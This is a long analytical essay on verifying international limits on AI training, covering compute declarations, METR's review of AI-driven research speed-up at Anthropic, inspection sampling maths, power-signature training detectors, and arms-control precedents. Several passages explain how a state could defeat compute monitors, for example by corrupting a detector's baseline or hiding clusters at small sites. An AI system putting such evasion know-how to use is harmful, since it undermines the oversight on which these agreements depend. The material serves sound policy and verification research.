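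An invitation to inspect is most convincing when the inspectors choose where to go. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It let the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, visit any relevant place, read the operating records of its enrichment plants and talk to former staff. The inspectors found no sign that its declaration of nuclear material was incomplete. South Africa had little to lose by giving full access, because it had already given up the weapons and wanted the world to know it. A state that still has secrets to protect will find it much harder to offer the same access.

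### What outsiders can confirm about AI

Evidence from outside is good for some parts of an AI declaration and nearly useless for others.

| Declared fact | Outside evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a site | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment; power supply | The type of chip, and how many sit idle |
| Total number of chips | Records from chipmakers, sellers and customs | Smuggled, resold, broken or stored chips |
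| Planned growth | Construction work and applications for power | Whether the chips will arrive |
| Dates and size of a training run | Changes in power use, together with the chip count | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
| Scores of a released model | The rival's own tests | How well the model would do with more computation or better tools |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Leaks and spying | Almost everything |
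| Algorithms | Published papers and released models | Methods that the developer keeps secret |

The invented Site 7 declared 100,000 chips and 150 megawatts of power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 150 megawatts could run about 107,000 chips. If a rival can estimate the power supply only to within 20 per cent, the true figure could be between 120 and 180 megawatts, enough for 86,000 to 129,000 chips. That range is consistent with the declaration, but also with 29,000 undeclared chips on top of the declared 100,000. The estimate would still rule out 200,000 chips, which may be all the rival needs if its analysts had been assuming that many.

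Power data mostly test *correctness*, which is whether the declared facts are true. Supply records are better for testing *completeness*, which is whether the state has declared everything it should have. Suppose sellers' records show that companies in a country bought 700,000 chips, but its declared sites contain 640,000. A rival can then ask about the other 60,000, which may have broken down or gone abroad. Supply records work best when a few foreign companies make the chips. If a state's own factories make them, it controls the supply records as well as the declaration.

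Power meters cannot detect a better algorithm, or a finished model that the developer keeps for its own staff. These facts matter most for judging a rival's pace, and someone has to go inside to learn them.

### METR inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, look at evidence of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Anthropic gave it data on training methods and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future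 one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

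Someone watching only Anthropic's releases could have missed much of this. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that internal models' scores rule out this pattern. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The time between that date and the release date directly measures part of the monitoring lag.

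The visit also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's declarations. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have thought the company was well short of two.

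Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. It did so on the grounds that this information could speed up other developers. METR could still say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and its conclusions were its own. But according to Cotra, who works at METR and has not seen the full version, Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

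Even a friendly legislature has not been able to see the redacted parts. On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

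A sceptical official in Beijing would have further reasons for doubt. METR is American and depends on the goodwill of American companies for future access. It worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could therefore say much more about the records it saw than about whether Anthropic had shown it everything. The official might also wonder whether a company about to sell shares wanted to appear to be making rapid progress.

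Some of these doubts are weaker than they look. METR disclosed the redactions and the dropped check, and it criticised the company's public wording, which a mouthpiece probably would not have done. It also reported that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. An official who accepts all this still has a wide range to plan for. A rival developer that kept improving at Anthropic's old rate would lose about four months of ground in a year if the true factor were 1.3, and two years if it were 3. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions might worry the official more, since it implies that the company knows things that would make its competitors faster. A government that already feared it was falling behind could take that as a reason to hurry or to spy on the company.

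## Designing inspections that catch cheating

METR entered Anthropic with the company's permission, and the company could refuse its requests. Inspectors who check a limit need rights that the host can't withdraw when they get close to finding a violation. To define those rights, negotiators have to settle five things, roughly in this order: the rule, the smallest violation that matters, how soon inspectors must find it, how likely they must be to find it, and who the inspectors will be.

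### The rule and the smallest violation

Some rules are much easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a data centre can count its chips, but looking at the chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. It concludes that they could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

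Inspectors also need to know the smallest violation they must catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans inspections around a *significant quantity* of nuclear material, roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The equivalent for AI is the smallest group of chips that could finish a forbidden training run in a useful time. Researchers often count chips in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training times are as follows.

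| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would be far easier to police, since inspectors could ignore any group smaller than a few thousand chips.

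As algorithms improve, the smallest group of chips worth finding also shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by looking for groups of 10,000 chips would be looking for groups of about 370 after three years.

### How soon inspectors must find it

The IAEA bases the timing of its checks on *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Material with a shorter conversion time needs more frequent checks. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

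For AI, the length of the training run serves the same purpose. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early detection as detection before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Suppose a forbidden run on 1,000 chips takes 29 days, and inspectors visit the hall once in every 90-day period, on a date the host can't predict. The chance that they arrive during the run is 29/90, or 32 per cent. If the host knows the date, the chance may be close to zero. Visits alone are too slow for runs this short, so most designs leave cameras, sensors or resident inspectors at the site.

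### How likely inspectors are to find it

Suppose a state has declared 200 halls and four of them break the rule. Inspectors visit 20, chosen at random. They find nothing only if all four are among the 180 halls they don't visit, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 35%

Inspectors would need 32 visits for a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation and 87 for a 90 per cent chance. If only one hall breaks the rule, 20 visits have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit the hall where it is happening. If they recognise only half, the 35 per cent chance of detection falls to 19 per cent.

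Repeated visits help catch a violation that lasts. Inspecting a new random sample of 20 halls every quarter would have an 82 per cent chance of catching at least one of the four within a year. Repeated visits help much less if the forbidden run takes only a month, because it could start and finish between inspections.

There is no natural target for the probability of detection. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 per cent of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). In an example from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors checking fresh reactor fuel have only a 50 per cent chance of finding a gross defect.

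One way to choose is to ask what would deter a cheat. If a state gains V by cheating undetected and loses L when caught, cheating pays when

(1 − p)V > pL

where p is the chance of detection. At 35 per cent, the penalty has to be nearly twice as large as the prize. At 90 per cent, a penalty one-ninth as large is enough. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world may see a prize that no penalty could match, and then even 90 per cent could be too low.

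### Halls that nobody declared

The sampling calculation only tests correctness. Inspectors draw their sample from the list of 200 halls, so they could visit every hall on it and still have no chance of finding one that was left off. The IAEA faced this problem in the early 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in countries where it had concentrated on declared facilities. In 1993 it began a programme to check completeness as well, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

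*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a hospital's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

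So satellites are fairly well suited to checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP but poorly suited to checking one of 10^24, which 1,000 chips can pass in a month. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

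Tracking AI chips may work better than looking for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips because few companies make them and because a state could spread one training run over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten considered 20.2 million AI chips, of which public records linked 15.7 million to an owner. They expect further work to leave roughly a million unexplained, which gives a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Public knowledge of data centres is less complete. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

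### Challenge inspections and who carries them out

Challenge inspections, which a party demands at short notice, can reach places the other side never declared. Six of the eight proposals include them. They are the main way for inspectors to get inside a hidden site, but inspectors need a good tip to know where to look. If 10,000 buildings could plausibly hold a forbidden cluster, 50 random visits would have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. If a whistleblower and some electricity records narrow the list to ten, five visits would have a 50 per cent chance.

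MIRI's draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council quickly votes to stop it. Under Article III of MIRI's draft, however, an executive council must approve inspections, and its two initial members, the United States and China, must agree on every decision. Taken by itself, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, so the chemical treaty's default is much safer.

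States may not use even a strong right to demand inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been reluctant to make a public accusation that might be wrong.

The choice of inspectors affects who will believe their findings. Under START each side sent its own inspectors, which is probably the best way to convince a suspicious government. But the host will worry that they have come to steal its methods. Other countries have more reason to believe an international body such as the IAEA. MIRI's draft combines the two, with American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and a technical body that shares what it learns with both governments. This seems better for an agreement that other states will join later.

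### Four designs for AI

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training and have the required properties, that the state has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones.

*Compute accounting* covers the known data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check enough of it to show that the unchecked chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 29,000. If inspectors can confirm 90 per cent of the register, the remaining 30,000 chip-days are just enough to hide one such run every month. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, hiding a forbidden run in the same gap would take about eight years.

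Scher and Thiergart suggest several ways to check the register. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can serve customers but can't easily join the others in a training run. Or they could attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record what the chip does.

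Baker and colleagues group possible checks into six layers: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Harack and colleagues propose installing specialised verification hardware in ordinary data centres. This hardware would work with a jointly verified data centre, which would run the checks without revealing the underlying data.

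MIRI's draft relies more on human inspectors. They have continuing access to the chips, and no training run above 10^22 FLOP may start until American and Chinese inspectors have approved it in writing. This is stricter than the version in which 30 days of silence counts as permission. Inspectors also check that the training code uses only approved techniques.

| Design | What it assumes | What could start at once | What needs longer |
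|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced state may cheat; governments strongly want an agreement | Counting chips and installing cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research; one device for existing chips might take under two years |
| Baker and colleagues | A determined state may cheat, using thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a state could get around today |
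| Harack and colleagues | Training works across small sites; algorithms improve fast; the rules cover secret military uses | Watching a rival's chip purchases and power stations from outside | Rules on computation, within about five years |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China distrust each other but both want a halt | Resident inspectors and a ban on large unmonitored clusters | Tamper-resistant chip features that would allow fewer inspections |

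The designs differ less in their technology than in how small a violation they need to catch. Inspections that look for training runs using thousands of chips for months make sense for a limit of 10^26 operations, but they would miss a 1,000-chip run that breaks MIRI's ban. Harack and colleagues assume that small data centres need checking too, which helps explain why they expect to need new hardware.

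MIRI can promise an earlier start because it accepts a much cruder remedy, which is to have operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine. Anyone can check that a data hall has no power. Better verification technology would mainly allow more chips to stay on. That matters politically because few governments would sign an agreement that shut down most of their AI industry.

### Trials in 2026

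In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI deliberately, Fortune (2026) reported. Some tools have at least reached the laboratory. The engineering firm Amodo describes two pilots in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In one, Amodo is building a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that records network traffic and recomputes declared work. In the other, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

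*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Software learned what permitted work looked like (serving a model to users, or sitting idle), without seeing any examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. In the main test, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

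Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson reports that they were 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but that one caught only 43 per cent of a kind of disguised training that was not among its examples. Building detectors from examples of permitted work instead seems a real improvement, because inspectors don't have to guess how an operator will cheat.

A serious weakness of the method is that it relies on a recording of permitted work made on the operator's own chips. An operator who corrupts that recording can hide training without setting off an alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training runs, but this exposes only some of the failures. Kimpson also didn't test the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

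False alarms are another problem. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no study had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors to investigate. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. A large training run should also trigger alarms on many chips at once, so a monitor could ignore isolated ones, but someone still has to show that this works in a full-sized hall.

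None of these trials helps with completeness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other methods. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, therefore discusses how the two countries could develop and test verification tools in ways that both trust.

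### What a clean inspection can change

Inspection is best at correcting a false belief that a rival is cheating, but how much it helps depends on where the cheating is suspected. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, split equally between cheating in declared halls and cheating at a hidden site. Inspectors visit enough declared halls to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any violation there, and find none. The government's estimate falls only to 19 per cent, and perfect inspection of every declared hall would lower it only to 18. Any further fall has to come from supply records, intelligence and challenge inspections.

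Even then the estimate would not reach zero. The IAEA, after decades of practice, says it can't provide absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead.

Inspectors who find no violation also learn little about how fast a rival is advancing within the rules. They may confirm that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without learning that the resulting model was twice as useful as last year's. Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would learn more because they could examine the training code and the model itself, but most proposals would keep these hidden from inspectors. The rival's intentions also remain unclear, since it may be keeping to a limit this year because it values the agreement or because it isn't ready to break it.

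### Whether inspectors would find out too late

Nuclear inspectors who find diverted plutonium can hope to get it back, but a trained model is a file that can easily be copied. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run a week after it ends, the state may already have copies elsewhere, and sealing the data center would achieve very little. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

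But large training runs take weeks, and monitors can act during them. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can ask for *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, and can order a pause if these show worrying abilities. Kimpson's monitor reacted within seconds. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, proposes measures that would interrupt training directly, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a new model can't leave the building. Its guess is that governments would need about a year to put these measures in place, and developers at least another year to find ways around them.

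This answers the objection fairly well for declared sites, provided the alarm comes early. A state caught halfway through a run still has a model trained with half the planned computation. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that model is only about eight months behind the finished one.

It does not answer the objection for a hidden site, which has no monitor to raise the alarm. It also does not help if a state openly expels the inspectors and starts training on chips it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this *breakout* could be quick. They chose to keep the world's AI chips so that people could go on using existing AI, although destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make breakout take a decade or more.

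Discovering cheating late is still useful, because a stolen or secretly trained model needs chips to run on, and running millions of copies at once takes a great many. If inspectors already watch most of the large data centres, they could limit how much the cheating state gains from its model. To do this, they would have to check what the chips are running as well as whether they are being used for training, which is more intrusive than the inspections most of these designs begin with.

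## Limiting what inspectors learn beyond compliance

An inspector who checks what a data centre's chips are running will also learn other things, such as how the developer organises its training and whether a military project shares the building. A government may refuse the inspection for that reason alone, even if it is keeping to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the *transparency-security trade-off* and argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that the first state could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race.

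### When no level of access works

The model has two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. The monitor can attack, start an arms race, or offer a peaceful division of whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Under an agreement, the other state doesn't arm and gets better offers in return, which the monitor withdraws if it detects cheating.

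Such an agreement can deter cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of one attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects it. G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if the monitor punishes it. S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left-hand side is what a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

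Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10 over all future periods, an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and δ is 0.9. The state expects 3 without an agreement and 6 once armed, so G is 3. S, the expected cost of the attempts that an agreement makes unnecessary, is 0.53. The monitor needs at least a 29 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. If being armed were worth 7 instead of 6, the monitor would need at least a 50 per cent chance.

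If satellites and spies can reach 29 per cent, the agreement needs no inspections. If they can't, the state has to let the monitor in. With these numbers, the state could expect about 3.2 from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which leaves at most 6.8 of the 10 for the monitor. So inspections must also not teach the monitor enough to get more than 6.8 by attacking or racing. If they did, no division of the 10 would satisfy both sides.

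| Monitoring | Chance of detecting an attempt to arm | What the monitor could get by attacking or racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 10% | 5.0 | Cheating pays |
| Light inspection | 20% | 5.5 | Cheating pays |
| Inspection that shields secrets | 40% | 6.0 | An agreement is possible |
| Full inspection | 60% | 7.0 | The monitor does better by breaking the agreement |

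These figures are invented, but they show how an agreement that would benefit both sides can be impossible. Without the inspection that protects secrets, every option in this example is either too weak to catch cheating or reveals too much.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. That is encouraging for AI, where a cheater might hope to gain a decisive advantage. But they assume that the two sides can divide whatever they are competing for, and world dominance may not be divisible.

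In the appendix to the article, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without an agreement will keep monitors out to protect its prospects in a conflict, even when everyone knows it is arming. Refusing to admit monitors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and governments believed that only intrusive inspections would reveal the switch. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany. But Britain refused them at home because they would show how unprepared it was, and the United States worried that Japanese visitors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

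In the early 1980s, during negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed much narrower access. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside. Inspectors also had a radiation detector that could tell them apart by their neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

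Better instruments only partly explain the change. Soviet leaders also came to think that their generals had used secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them. Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can always say that it endangers secrets, so the historical record may overstate how often the trade-off was the real obstacle.

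### Iraq after the Gulf War

In April 1991, after Iraq had been driven out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, UNSCOM, would check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the nuclear one. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq had disarmed.

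Iraq destroyed its weapons largely in secret, along with many of the records. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi documents and recordings, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Iraq later could not convincingly prove that the undeclared weapons were gone.

The inspectors still learned a great deal. In September 1991 they found documents describing Iraq's work on nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials tried to stop them leaving with the papers. When inspectors produced evidence, Iraq admitted to a planned uranium enrichment plant and a nuclear weapons research site. It accepted long-term monitoring in 1993, and in July 1995 it admitted to a past biological weapons programme but denied having put the agents into weapons.

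Kamil fled to Jordan that August and told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads and a crash programme in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials quickly packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that the officials had genuinely been trying to disclose what Iraq had hidden, and that most concealment ended in 1995. But at the time, the documents persuaded Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

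UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons, and asked to enter presidential palaces and security offices. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and the organisation that had concealed the weapons also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the government. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, and recordings show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to him.

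American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 and readmitted inspectors in 2002, but the United States invaded the next year and found no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that American intelligence had based its belief in continuing programmes almost entirely on presumption. Analysts thought Iraq was so good at concealment that they did not expect to find direct evidence. Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons and expected concealment to succeed 95 per cent of the time. An inspection that found nothing would leave that analyst 79 per cent sure.

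*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the problem that the United States could not credibly promise to lift the sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained in a recorded meeting that Iraq had given up its weapons and had not received even a piece of bread in return. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq disarmed. The next year, Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam from power. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

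This explains the early years better. Iraqi leaders hid evidence of weapons that no longer existed because they expected every admission to bring more punishment, and they became much more open after Kamil revealed their secrets. Coe and Vaynman's account better explains which sites stayed closed to inspectors. Even according to the chapter, fear of an overthrow mattered more later in the decade, especially after 1998.

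Even perfect protection for Saddam's secrets might not have won his cooperation with inspectors if a clean report could not end the sanctions. An AI agreement therefore needs to state what a country gains when inspectors find that it has complied, and its rival needs to be able to deliver that benefit.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states can limit some technologies but not others. They classify technologies by *distinguishability*, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by *integration*, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

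| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states used their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites from about 1970: no lasting limits |

Nuclear inspectors have to go inside a plant because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Governments can usually tolerate this, since inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft from seeing a reactor. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would make an attack less likely.

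Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

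The study covers 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time. Only one agreement emerged in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections. The pattern is suggestive, but some categories are very small, and the easiest has only two examples. Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman's earlier work about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet decision to put military missiles in underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, and the second suggests that states can make a technology easier to check by changing how they use it.

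### Where AI data centres belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what AI they possess, though a rival could then respond only after the harm was done. Their forecast is about AI systems, and their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it provides no direct evidence about limits on chips.

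A large data centre is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for. The same chips can serve a shopping website in the morning and a military project in the afternoon, because the operator only has to load a different program. Different uses are also closely integrated, since one site may hold commercial products, unpublished research and intelligence work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore places large clusters somewhere between missiles in silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is hard to observe.

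How badly the trade-off affects an AI agreement depends on the rule. If the agreement bans military AI, inspectors have to find out what each program is for, which is about as revealing as an inspection can be. A limit on the size of training runs applies regardless of purpose, so inspectors only have to tell a large training run from other work. They need to learn even less to check a limit on the number of chips.

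States could also reduce integration by putting large training runs in halls used for nothing else. An inspector there would see no customers' data and no intelligence work. Inspections would still expose the training methods, and the developer would lose the flexibility of moving chips between jobs. Inspectors would also need to do some checking in the other halls, because a cheat could train the forbidden model in one of them.

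### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them. The same software that detects an undeclared run in the data can also detect information that the monitored country did not mean to share.

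Suppose a site reports every day how busy its chips are. The reports show whether a large training run is under way, but after a year they also show how often the laboratory starts new experiments, how long its chips are out of service, and how quickly it recovers. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them again in five years with much better AI, so a cautious government would have to judge today's disclosure by what the other side might infer from it then.

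According to Daley, fear of spying and demands for stricter checks reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so increase the fear of spying.

In the earlier example, this could break an agreement that had been working. Suppose better software raises the shielded inspection's chance of detecting an attempt to arm from 40 to 50 per cent, but also raises, from 6.0 to 6.9, what the monitor could get by attacking or racing. The monitor would then have more to gain from breaking the agreement than from keeping it.

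Better analysis doesn't always have this effect. If it raised the detection rate of satellites and spies from 10 to 30 per cent, the two states could do without inspections. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites helped make several Cold War agreements possible in this way. So the loop is most likely when better software mainly extracts more from data the inspected state hands over, and least likely when it improves what a rival can see from outside.

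### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main demand is *filterability*. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. It is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they don't need.

Nuclear physicists have worked for years on the similar problem of confirming that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. One approach compares the warhead with a *template*, another warhead that both sides have already accepted as genuine. The complete spectrum of either would reveal too much, so the method in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) records only the few counts an inspector needs to accept or reject the warhead.

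*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes another design, which puts a foil between the warhead and the detector. Only the host knows what the foil contains. As a simplified example, suppose the warhead contributes 40 to the reading and the foil contributes 25. The inspectors see 65 for both the template and the warhead under test, so they learn that the two match, but not that either contributes 40.

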